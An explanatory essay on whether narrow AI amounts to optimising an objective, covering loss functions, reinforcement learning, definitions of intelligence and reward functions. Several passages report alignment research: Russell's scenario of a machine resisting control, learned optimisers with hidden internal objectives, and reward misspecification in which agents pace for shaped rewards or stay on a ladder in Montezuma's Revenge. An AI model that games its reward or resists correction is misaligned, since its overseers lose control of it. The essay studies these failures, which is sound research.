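# Narrow AI as Optimisation of an Objective, and Whether Modern Machine Learning Fits

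## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Narrow AI is AI that works on a single task or in a single domain, such as chess, driving or sorting email. General AI would learn a broad range of tasks, as a person does. The difference is a matter of degree. *Narrow AI*, an entry on a discussion forum for AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), describes large language models as fairly general, because text is such a large domain, but not as general as a human.

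Writers disagree about what the limit consists in: the range of tasks, the ability to adapt, or something else. One answer appeals to optimisation, the choice among many possibilities of one that makes some number as high or as low as possible. Mathematicians call the function that yields the number the objective. On this view a chess program is narrow because it has one number to raise, the value of its position, and one small world to raise it in. A statement about how current systems work tends to come along with this answer, and the whole claim then has two premises:

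1. Narrow AI is the optimisation of a fixed objective, a function that gives a number to each state of some limited domain.
2. Modern machine learning does this.

A state is a description of how things stand, such as the position of the pieces on a board or the stock in a warehouse. The premises are independent, since someone could accept the definition but deny that neural networks meet it, or accept that networks optimise but deny that this has anything to do with narrowness.

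The claim has no single standard source. The closest is Russell's (2022) account, in *If We Succeed*, of what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve it. His examples include a problem solver that looks for the lowest-cost sequence of actions leading to a goal, and a reinforcement learning system that learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. He adds that control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility. But Russell is describing AI in general, and he mentions narrow, application-specific systems only to say that general-purpose ones would bring far greater benefits. The functions he lists also take different inputs. A cost may be a function of the state of the world, whereas the loss in machine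 learning is, during training, a function of the numbers inside a model. Whether machine learning satisfies the definition depends largely on that difference.

### Models, parameters and loss

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples labelled with the correct answers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what the European Union's AI Act covers, use a spam filter as their example. People label a collection of emails as spam or not spam, and training finds patterns in these data that the filter can apply to new emails.

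Training adjusts a model, a function f that turns an input x into an output. The input must consist of numbers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a model that takes a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, represented as 30,000 numbers (three for each pixel), and outputs 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The output also depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which textbooks write as θ. A straight line has two parameters, while a large language model has billions.

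A loss is a number that measures the model's error. For a single example it compares the output f(x; θ) with the correct answer y. Training works with the average over all N examples, for which the lecture slides *Empirical risk minimization* give the general formula:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, and Σᵢ sums over examples 1 to N. The data are fixed, so L depends only on θ. A common choice for ℓ is half the squared difference between output and answer. Hanada derives it by assuming that errors follow a bell curve of constant width. Under that assumption, the parameters that minimise the total squared loss also make the observed data most probable. Hanada adds that preferring such parameters is a choice rather than a theorem.

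Gradient descent is the basic method for lowering L. Hanada compares it to finding a valley in the dark with the help of a ball: let the ball roll a little, stop it, let it roll again. Each step replaces θ by

θ − ε · dL/dθ

where dL/dθ is the slope of the loss at the current θ, and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose a spam filter counts how many phrases from a fixed list occur in a message, and multiplies this count x by a single parameter θ to get a spam score. The data are two emails, a legitimate one with one such phrase (x = 1, y = 0) and a spam with three (x = 3, y = 1). Training starts at θ = 0, so both scores are 0, the errors y − θx are 0 and 1, and the average loss is ½ · (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.25. The slope of the loss is −(0 · 1 + 1 · 3)/2 = −1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step moves θ from 0 to 0.15. The scores become 0.15 and 0.45, and the loss drops to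 about 0.081.

This step has cut the loss by two thirds, but if the filter blocks emails that score above 0.5, its decisions haven't changed and the spam still gets through. Another step brings θ to 0.225 and the spam's score to 0.675, so the filter blocks it. The loss is lowest at θ = 0.3, where it is still 0.025 because no single multiplier fits both emails. A learning rate of 0.5 would have moved θ from 0 to 0.75 and raised the loss to about 0.53.

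With many parameters the procedure is the same, with one slope for each parameter. Hanada notes that it finds only a local minimum, a point lower than those around it but perhaps not the lowest of all. A low average on the training emails also does not show how well the filter will do on future mail, so developers keep a test set out of the training.

### States, actions and rewards

Some tasks have no list of correct answers. A robot arm that grasps objects, one of the Commission's examples of reinforcement learning, improves by trial and error. The state might be the angles of the arm's joints and the position of a cup. An action is something the arm can do next, such as closing its gripper, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. When the policy is a neural network, it is also a model with parameters, like the spam filter. After an action, the learning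 algorithm receives a reward, a single number (say 1 if the gripper holds the cup and 0 otherwise), and uses it to update the model. Designers often use a discount factor to make later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts as 0.81.

*Introduction to RL*, a set of study notes, states that the sole objective of the agent, meaning whatever picks the actions, is to maximise its total reward over the long run. The premise about machine learning gets much of its appeal from statements like this, because reward, unlike loss, can depend directly on the state of the arm's surroundings.

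In *If You Want to Know What AI Does*, Powell uses the contrast to argue against the premise. He points out that supervised learning always minimises the gap between outputs and labels. To plan a warehouse's orders, by contrast, somebody must choose what to minimise and write down how the stock changes with each order and each day's demand. Such programs are therefore highly specialised, just as Google Maps can only find shortest paths. So Powell holds something close to the optimisation definition of narrow AI but denies that neural networks fall under it.

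The contrast is sound for supervised learning, but his further conclusion is wrong that machine learning models can only ever pursue a match with their training data. Reinforcement learning trains neural networks on reward, with no labels to match. He also infers what the finished network can do from what training minimises, but knowing what training minimises is not enough to establish that.

### What might be doing the optimising

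There are at least three places to look for an optimiser: the training process, which changes the parameters; the trained model, which is the network as it runs afterwards with its parameters fixed; and the wider arrangement that includes both, along with the developers, data, retraining and deployed system. The Commission similarly distinguishes a building phase from a use phase, and allows that an element of its definition of an AI system, such as objectives, may appear in one phase and not persist in the other.

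*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the purpose a system was optimised for from the goal, if any, that the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimiser is the person who searched through possible designs and chose the cap. Definitions of an optimiser differ. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.

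A full-sized spam filter can be a neural network with millions of parameters. Its training process optimises, or comes close enough to treat as optimisation for now. At each step, it computes the slope of a loss and moves the parameters in the direction that reduces it. This objective takes parameters as its input and is calculated from a fixed collection of old emails, not from anyone's inbox.

The trained filter, by contrast, computes a score for each message by multiplying and adding, and a high score sends the message to the junk folder. It does not compare possible verdicts by their loss, and it could not, because nobody has yet supplied the correct label for a new message. The developers could delete the loss function and all the training emails, and the filter would run as before. When spammers change their spelling, its error rate rises and stays high. It is therefore not an optimiser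 under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use. They take the same view of image classifiers in general, but not of every network, because training could in principle produce one that runs a planning algorithm internally.

The filter arguably has an objective, which is to separate spam from other mail. The Commission would accept this, since its guidelines recognise implicit objectives, which an observer may deduce from a system's behaviour. But objectives of that sort are easy to attribute. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

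When users report the misspelt spam to the company that runs the filter, its developers add the reports to the data, retrain the network and perhaps move the cutoff, and the error rate falls again. This wider process does push the state of people's inboxes towards a target and bring it back after a disturbance. But people do much of the pushing, and their goal differs from minimising the loss. A plain average of squared errors gives the same weight to a blocked job offer and a missed advertisement for pills, which an email company would not consider equal mistakes. The Commission similarly distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which the provider fulfils partly by other means, such as the workflow around the system. The company can also change its goal, for example by deciding next year to care more about fraud than about advertising.

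The spam filter therefore never quite fits the definition in the first premise. Its training process has a fixed objective, but that objective is over parameters, not states of the world. The company does steer states of the world towards an aim, but it is free to revise that aim. The running filter, which most people would call the narrow AI, classifies emails without using an objective.

Some programs optimise while they run. A route planner compares paths by a measure such as distance or travel time, and Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, considered many possible sequences of moves. The optimisation definition suits such programs well, but the European Commission does not count all of them as AI. Its non-binding guidelines include search and optimisation methods among the techniques of AI, yet they exclude from the legal definition a chess program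 that uses minimax (a search for the move with the best outcome against the opponent's strongest replies) and scores positions by a predefined rule. They exclude it because it applies set rules and does not learn from data.

### Why the answer matters for alignment

Much of the classic worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue their objective too well. Russell's version assumes only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. Such a machine may take pre-emptive steps to secure the objective they gave it, and they may lose control of it entirely. The argument requires a running system that has an objective, and a training process that lowers a loss and then stops does not by itself produce such a system. A spam filter with a badly chosen loss will discard job offers, but it will not resist being replaced, because it does not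 compare a future in which it runs with one in which it does not. If training did produce a network that optimises, the loss might be a poor guide to what it optimises for. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the programmers never specify that internal objective directly, so it may agree with the training objective on the training data and differ from it on other data.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) write in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the feared scenario assumes systems that remain coherent optimisers over a long horizon, and that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning, so developers have to train them to act as such. They gave several 2025 reasoning models the same tasks many times and split the errors into a consistent part and a part that varied between attempts. The varying share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is some evidence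 that those models do not steadily pursue a wrong goal. However, the split requires tasks with a known target, such as multiple-choice questions and coding problems with unit tests, and newer models may behave differently. Hägele and colleagues still expect that consistent error could come to dominate as models grow more capable if developers specify the training objective badly.

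## Ways of defining narrow AI

Alternatives to the optimisation definition of narrow AI are based on the range of a system's tasks, how well it copes with change, or where its goals come from. These definitions concern different properties and classify language models differently, but the difference is easy to overlook because they all classify chess programs the same way.

### Range of tasks

According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), the standard textbook definition of narrow AI is AI limited to a single task or domain. Writers differ about how broad a general AI would have to be. For Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, it must be able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable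 Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts such definitions by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important part of what humans can do.

A definition of this kind needs a way to count tasks and domains, and there is no agreed way to do so. A language model translates, summarises, answers questions and writes code. Kriuk objects that calling it narrow because it "only does language" makes the word "domain" meaningless, while calling it general because it does many things with language removes the distinction between narrow and general. Chess raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since openings and endgames could count as one task or two. Systems can sometimes be compared without counting tasks, because one system is narrower than another if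 the other can do everything it does and more. But this test cannot rank a chess program against a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because they have no task in common.

"Weak AI" is sometimes a synonym for narrow AI, but the philosopher John Searle introduced the term in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Neither view concerns the range of tasks a machine can do. A machine that did every human job without any understanding would be general, but it would not be evidence for strong AI in Searle's sense.

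### Optimisation across domains

Russell's standard model, which is also the approach of his textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, fits a chess program and an imagined general AI equally well, so it needs a further condition to distinguish them.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. On this account, a narrow AI is an efficient optimiser in one domain. By optimisation he means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in the system's preferences. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimisation power in an arbitrary domain. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he divides that power by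 the resources a system needs, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building it. It is not obvious how to carry out the division, since it requires deciding how many hours of a programmer's work equal a gigabyte of memory.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), proposed a more exact measure. They compared definitions of intelligence from psychology and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

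Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in the light of everything the agent has so far observed, done and received as reward.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward in the light of the same history.
- E is the set of environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
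- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on some chosen reference computer.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every additional bit of complexity. Some weighting is necessary because E is infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they want to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A polynomial can fit the same four numbers and continue with 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

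Suppose, unrealistically, that chess has a complexity of 20 bits and a simple guessing game has one of 10. An agent that earns the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere has a score of 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000001. An agent that earns 0.1 at the guessing game and nothing elsewhere has a score of about 0.0001, a hundred times as much. A specialist in anything complicated therefore gets a very low score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests restricting E to a smaller set of environments to measure skill within a domain. A narrow AI would then be an agent with a high score on some small set and a low score on the full one.

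Nobody can calculate the full score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The weights also depend on the reference computer, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of computer as highly nontrivial.

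Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent can score well on an objective without having one, a possibility that the phrase "optimising an objective" hides. The definition requires almost nothing of the agent, which could be an algorithm that prints the digits of the square root of *e*. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time, so a keyboard with its 1 key stuck down would play optimally despite having no objective. The rewards come from the environment, and an agent may collect them by pursuing them or in some other way.

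An agent can have a fixed objective and still be general. Legg and Hutter decided against building a known goal into each agent because it would limit the agent to that goal. They gave it a reward signal instead. The agent's goal is always to get more reward, but what earns reward can vary, from winning a game to solving a puzzle. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI maximises expected reward across all the computable environments it might be in. No computer could run it, but by construction it has the highest possible universal intelligence, and its objective never changes.

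### Adaptation

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and treat this as a question about time. The adult can do more today, while the child may learn faster. A definition based on the range of tasks someone can do favours the adult, and some writers think it therefore measures the wrong thing.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task shows little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. The full definition also accounts for the scope of tasks and how far they differ from what the system has seen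 before.

Chollet uses this to explain why people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. The inference fails for a program that researchers built to play chess. In his view, the intelligence was in the researchers' work, which produced the program.

He grades systems by the novelty they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation does not generalise, because no position is new to it. A classifier that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally, to new examples of a familiar task. Broad generalisation would mean handling unforeseen situations across a whole category of tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to new kinds of task, and humans are his example.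 On this scale, a narrow system achieves local generalisation at most.

Chollet thought in 2019 that even the most advanced systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation. This view is harder to defend for language-model agents that work on unfamiliar software projects. It is also harder to check. His test requires situations that are new to both the system and its developers, and developers who train a model on a large part of the internet cannot easily tell what the training data contained.

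In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. For example, an expert who could no longer form new memories would still seem intelligent when diagnosing a patient.

Kriuk defines a system as narrow in a given setting if a person has to change its behaviour from outside whenever the setting changes in a way that calls for different behaviour. Under this definition, capability and narrowness vary independently. Kriuk judges today's large models mostly narrow because people have to re-prompt them, fine-tune them or rebuild the software around them when circumstances change.

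A thermostat is a problem for the definition, which, read literally, implies that it is not narrow. When someone opens a window, the environment changes in a way that calls for different behaviour, and the thermostat switches on the heating without help. Kriuk could reply that only a change in the system's rule counts as an adjustment, and that a thermostat follows the same rule throughout. But a prompt is an input that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so on that reading a model's response to a prompt would not count as an adjustment either, and prompting is a large part of Kriuk's evidence about language models.

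The book also offers a number, the adaptivity index:

α = (1 − h/h_max) · ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, h_max is the number for a specialist system tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. A system that needs 5 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 90 per cent as well, has an index of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Kriuk calls the index crude and admits that developers could game it by making the same choices earlier and presenting them as constants. But unlike a count of tasks, the index measures how much human work goes into a system that appears to run by itself.

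### Where the objective comes from

In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone other than the agent decides what earns reward. People often choose their own goals, and *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) suggests that the ability to make new objectives may be an important characteristic of human-like intelligence. The paper cites an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds saw pencils on a wall, some within reach and others they had to jump for. Most of the children took an easy pencil when told to fetch one, but they tended to go for the high ones when invited to play a game to get the pencil.

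Gershman models this with two levels of choice. At the upper level the agent picks a goal, such as reaching the end of a maze. That choice fixes a reward function, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and at the lower level the agent looks for a policy that collects it. The quantity that guides the choice of goals is what he calls a subjective function, because it depends on the agent's own state. His candidate is expected prediction error, the total amount by which the agent's coming experience will turn out better than its estimates. When one adds up these errors, most of the terms cancel and leave

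U = V − V̂

where V is the total discounted reward that the agent's policy will really bring, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it. If reaching the end of the maze is worth 0.8 and the agent expects 0.2, then U is 0.6 and the maze is attractive. Once the agent has learned the maze, its estimate rises to 0.8, U falls to 0, and it looks for something else to do. An agent that simply maximised reward would go back to the end of the same maze for as long as it paid.

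Gershman does not define narrow AI, but his proposal suggests that a system is narrow if it can pursue only objectives that come from outside it. Whether an objective comes from outside, however, depends on how the system is described. Gershman points out that the two-level problem can always be rewritten as an ordinary one by including the agent's internal state in the state of the environment, which gives the agent a single, unchanging objective. Even in the two-level version, a designer chose the formula for U. Gershman defends that version because searching for a policy is easier once a goal is in place, and because it resembles how people behave. He has not yet turned it into a practical algorithm.

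### Four systems compared

The table applies these definitions to four systems. Deep Blue searched millions of positions a second and scored them with a formula that its designers had written and tuned. AlphaFold is a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. The agent is a 2026 language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser and a command line, until it finishes its user's task.

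| System | Range of tasks | Optimisation | Adaptation | Origin of objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Narrow: holds one temperature | Narrow, if holding a target counts as optimising | Narrow: it learns nothing, and people must modify it for other uses | Outside: the owner sets the temperature |
| Deep Blue | Narrow: plays chess | Narrow: searches for good moves in chess alone | Narrow: people would have to reprogram it for new rules | Outside: designers wrote the scoring formula |
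| AlphaFold | Narrow: predicts protein structures | Doubtful: training lowered a loss, but the trained network does not choose actions to reach a goal | Narrow: handles new proteins, but people must retrain it for other work | Outside: developers chose the loss |
| Language-model agent | Fairly general: many kinds of work on a computer | Fairly general by results; whether it has an objective of its own is in dispute | Disputed: adjusts within a task, while people supply tools and retraining | Mostly outside: the user sets the task |

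The entry for the agent's objective needs a qualification, because such agents constantly set their own sub-goals, such as finding out why a test fails. Gershman distinguishes choosing a sub-task under a fixed reward function from choosing the reward function itself. By that standard, an agent that breaks its user's request into sub-tasks has not created a new objective.

The optimisation column fits Deep Blue best. The scoring formula is an objective in the strict sense, a function from positions to numbers, and the program uses it to choose moves. But Deep Blue could do nothing else because its knowledge of which moves are possible, and what they lead to, was specific to chess, not because of the formula. Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had worked on it.

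AlphaFold is just as narrow, but on a strict definition of optimiser it has no objective when it runs. AIXI has a fixed objective and is as general as an agent can be. Having an objective is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being narrow. Language models before reinforcement learning may be fairly general systems with no objective, if Hägele and colleagues are right that they are not yet optimisers. "Objective" could be used more loosely, to mean whatever a system's behaviour tends to bring about. AlphaFold would then have an objective, but so would every other system in the table, including the general ones. On either usage, having an objective does not determine whether a system is narrow, so the optimisation definition needs the words "limited domain" to exclude general systems such as AIXI. With those words, it is the definition by range of tasks plus a requirement to have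 an objective, which AlphaFold may not meet.

Powell sorts AI into seven levels according to what the methods optimise. Level 1 is hand-written rules, and levels 2 to 4 are supervised learning, from simple statistics to large language models. Level 5 finds the best solution to a problem whose facts are all known, such as the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of equations, and level 6 handles decisions that unfold over time under uncertainty. He regards level 7, a machine with ideas of its own, as science fiction. His specialised programs, such as the warehouse planner, belong to levels 5 and 6, where people choose the objective. This makes narrowness and optimising an objective seem to belong together, but the planner is narrow because its equations describe only warehouses. A reinforcement learning algorithm that learned from experience how its surroundings work would also have an objective,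 but not that restriction.

The European Union's AI Act treats having an objective and being general-purpose as separate properties. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but need not. A general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A spam filter and a chatbot can both have objectives in the Act's sense, but only the model behind the chatbot is likely to be general-purpose.

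### Whether all intelligence is narrow

Some researchers deny that there is any general intelligence for narrow AI to contrast with. Their main argument starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, which imply that no learning or search method beats all others on average across all possible problems. For example, suppose someone has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must guess whether the next is 0 or 1. Only two four-digit strings are possible, 0000 and 0001. If both are equally likely, "expect the same again" and "expect a change" are right equally often, and so is any other rule. A rule can do better only if some patterns are more common than others.

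Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a system good at everything is impossible. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. In their view, humans are specialists too. Evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and they seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, yet writing a program that beats him is not particularly difficult.

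Hassabis objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time and memory are always limited, and that within those limits humans can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but the fraction may still include most of the problems people care about.

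The neuroscientist Blake Richards, who uses the same theorem, concedes that the set of all possible tasks includes bizarre ones that nobody needs, and that no proof rules out a system good at all the useful ones. But he doubts that one system will ever predict protein structures, manage traffic, design materials and also chat about a visit from someone's grandmother. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure for a similar reason. The measure gives more weight to simple environments than to complex ones, and with unequal weights one method can be better than another on average.

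In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes uses "general" to mean "not specific", as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", rather than "true without exception". He also thinks Richards pictures the wrong kind of system. An AI as general as a very competent human would not need to know already how to fold proteins. It would download AlphaFold or, if AlphaFold did not exist, read the literature and try to invent it. Predicting protein structures and directing traffic have little in common, but designing and building a system for each takes many of the same abilities. Byrnes imagines giving the young John von Neumann thirty years, a laboratory and a budget for each problem. He thinks it is not outlandish to expect success, and sees no reason why a machine could not run the same calculations.

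The argument from resources is also somewhat weaker here, since the same knowledge can serve many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure, and harm performance when they compete for a model's capacity. Their goal for the field is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns. They decline to call this system general, though it would be general by Byrnes's usage and by most of the definitions above.

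The remaining disagreement is about engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse than a specialist at each task, unless it contains specialised parts. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises a related doubt about whether building a general intelligence is a good way to reach a goal in one domain. It gives chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as examples of games that machines mastered without general intelligence. However, people designed the specialist systems in both cases, and Byrnes expects a general AI to take over that design work.

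## Cost, reward and utility functions over states

Under the optimisation definition, a narrow AI raises or lowers a function over the states of its domain. At least five functions in machine learning and decision theory seem like candidates. They take different inputs, have different origins and matter at different times.

| Function | Input | Who or what supplies it | When a program or person computes it |
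|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | A model's parameters (the data stay fixed) | Developers choose the formula and the data | At each update during training |
| Cost function over states | A state of a board, a machine or the world | A designer, or whoever bears the cost | While a planner compares options, or when someone judges the result |
| Reward function | The latest step: a state, an action and the next state | A designer, or a model that has learned from people's judgements | After each action, mostly during training |
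| Value function | A state, for a given policy | It follows from the reward, the policy and the environment; algorithms estimate it | During training, and in some systems when they choose an action |
| Utility function | An outcome, which may be a single state or a whole history | An agent's preferences, from which a theorist reconstructs it | When the agent or an observer compares options |

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so a planner that minimises storage cost also maximises the corresponding reward, and a cost of 500 is a reward of −500. The loss cannot be converted into a reward this way because it is a function of the model's parameters, not of states. Minimising a loss does not by itself produce a system that minimises a cost over states.

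Suppose a company trains a network to predict next week's storage cost from the contents of a warehouse. For one set of contents, the true cost is 500 and the network predicts 400. Training moves the prediction towards 500. Once the prediction reaches 500, the loss on this example is zero, but the storage still costs 500. To reduce the cost, the company needs something that chooses what to order, such as a program that searches through many possible orders and uses the network to predict the storage cost after each one. This program minimises a predicted cost over states while it runs, and it would do the same if a hand-written formula replaced the network.

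A low loss can still lead to low costs indirectly. A network that learns to copy an excellent planner's orders will keep costs down because the planner did. It will also copy the planner's bad habits, since its loss measures only how far its orders differ from the recorded ones. Reinforcement learning brings the two kinds of function closer together, because a reward function gives each setting of a policy's parameters a score, the policy's expected total reward, which training can aim to raise.

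### Reward and value in a corridor

A reward function covers a single step, while a value function covers everything that follows. The Bellman equation, which has its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, connects the two:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

- V(s) is the value of state s under the policy π.
- π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s.
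- P(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′.
- r(s, a, s′) is the reward for the step.
- γ is the discount factor.

The value of a state is the reward the agent can expect from its next step, plus the discounted value of the state that step leads to.

An agent can step left or right in a corridor with three cells, A, B and C, and a goal to the right of C. It receives a reward of 1 on entering the goal and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the policy "always step right", the values can be calculated backwards from the goal. The episode ends at the goal, so the goal's value is 0. The value of C is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, the value of B is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under the policy "always step left", the reward function is the same, but the agent ends up against the wall in A and all three values are 0.

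For the best possible policy, the equation uses the highest value among the available actions instead of an average over them. This doesn't change the values in the corridor, because stepping right is best everywhere. The values do help an agent choose an action, though. In A, both actions give an immediate reward of 0, but stepping right is worth 0.81, while stepping into the wall leaves the agent in A and is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

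### Reward functions that mix ends with means

An agent that starts by wandering at random may take a long time to find a reward that comes only at the end of a corridor, so designers may want to reward progress as well. Suppose the agent gets 0.9 each time it arrives in B and 1 each time it arrives in C, on top of the 1 for the goal. From C, finishing is worth 1, while pacing between B and C forever is worth about 9.5 after discounting. An agent that maximises this reward therefore never finishes.

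Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a much smaller mistake can have the same effect. They say that a substitute reward function conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) · r + β · V

where r is what the person really wants, V is the value function of the best policy, and β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. Their example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds only rarely. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, with a large reward, and from there it returns to the common state.

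Let the large reward be 100 and the chance of leaving the common state 1 in 100 per step. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the substitute function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1. Under the substitute, a circuit earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximises the substitute stays there, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this result if the large reward is large enough and the chance of leaving small enough. Conflation is dangerous here because the agent can rarely return to the high-reward state but can easily stay in one that is valuable only as a way to get there.

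People's own choices can lead to this kind of mistake. In a common method of reward learning, people compare short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices on the assumption that they prefer the clip with more reward. But someone who compares a step from A to B with a step from A into the wall will prefer the first because B is closer to the goal, even though neither clip contains any reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge clips partly by the value of their final state, and compare single steps that together link all the states, then the learned function is the value function plus a constant, an error that even unlimited data would not correct.

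The learning algorithm also has a loss of its own, which takes a candidate reward function, rather than a state, as input and measures how badly that function predicts people's choices. In the theorem, the algorithm minimises this loss perfectly, but the function over states it learns is still not the one people had in mind.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition is probably too strict for real settings. They do cite a similar case from a 2018 experiment with learned rewards, in which an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. The learned reward function gave a high reward for the climb, and the agent could stay there indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

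Designers can reward progress more safely by adding γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function of states. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If Φ is the value function of the corridor, a step from B to C adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and a step back adds 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, so pacing now loses reward.

### What a reward function can express

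In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. If this idea, called the reward hypothesis, is true, the optimisation definition can describe any goal a narrow AI might have. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that its truth depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

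If a goal is a single way of behaving, the hypothesis holds trivially. For any policy that picks one action in each state, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs a reward function that gives +1 when the agent takes that action and −1 otherwise. But a designer who could write down this reward function would already have the policy and would not need an agent to find it.

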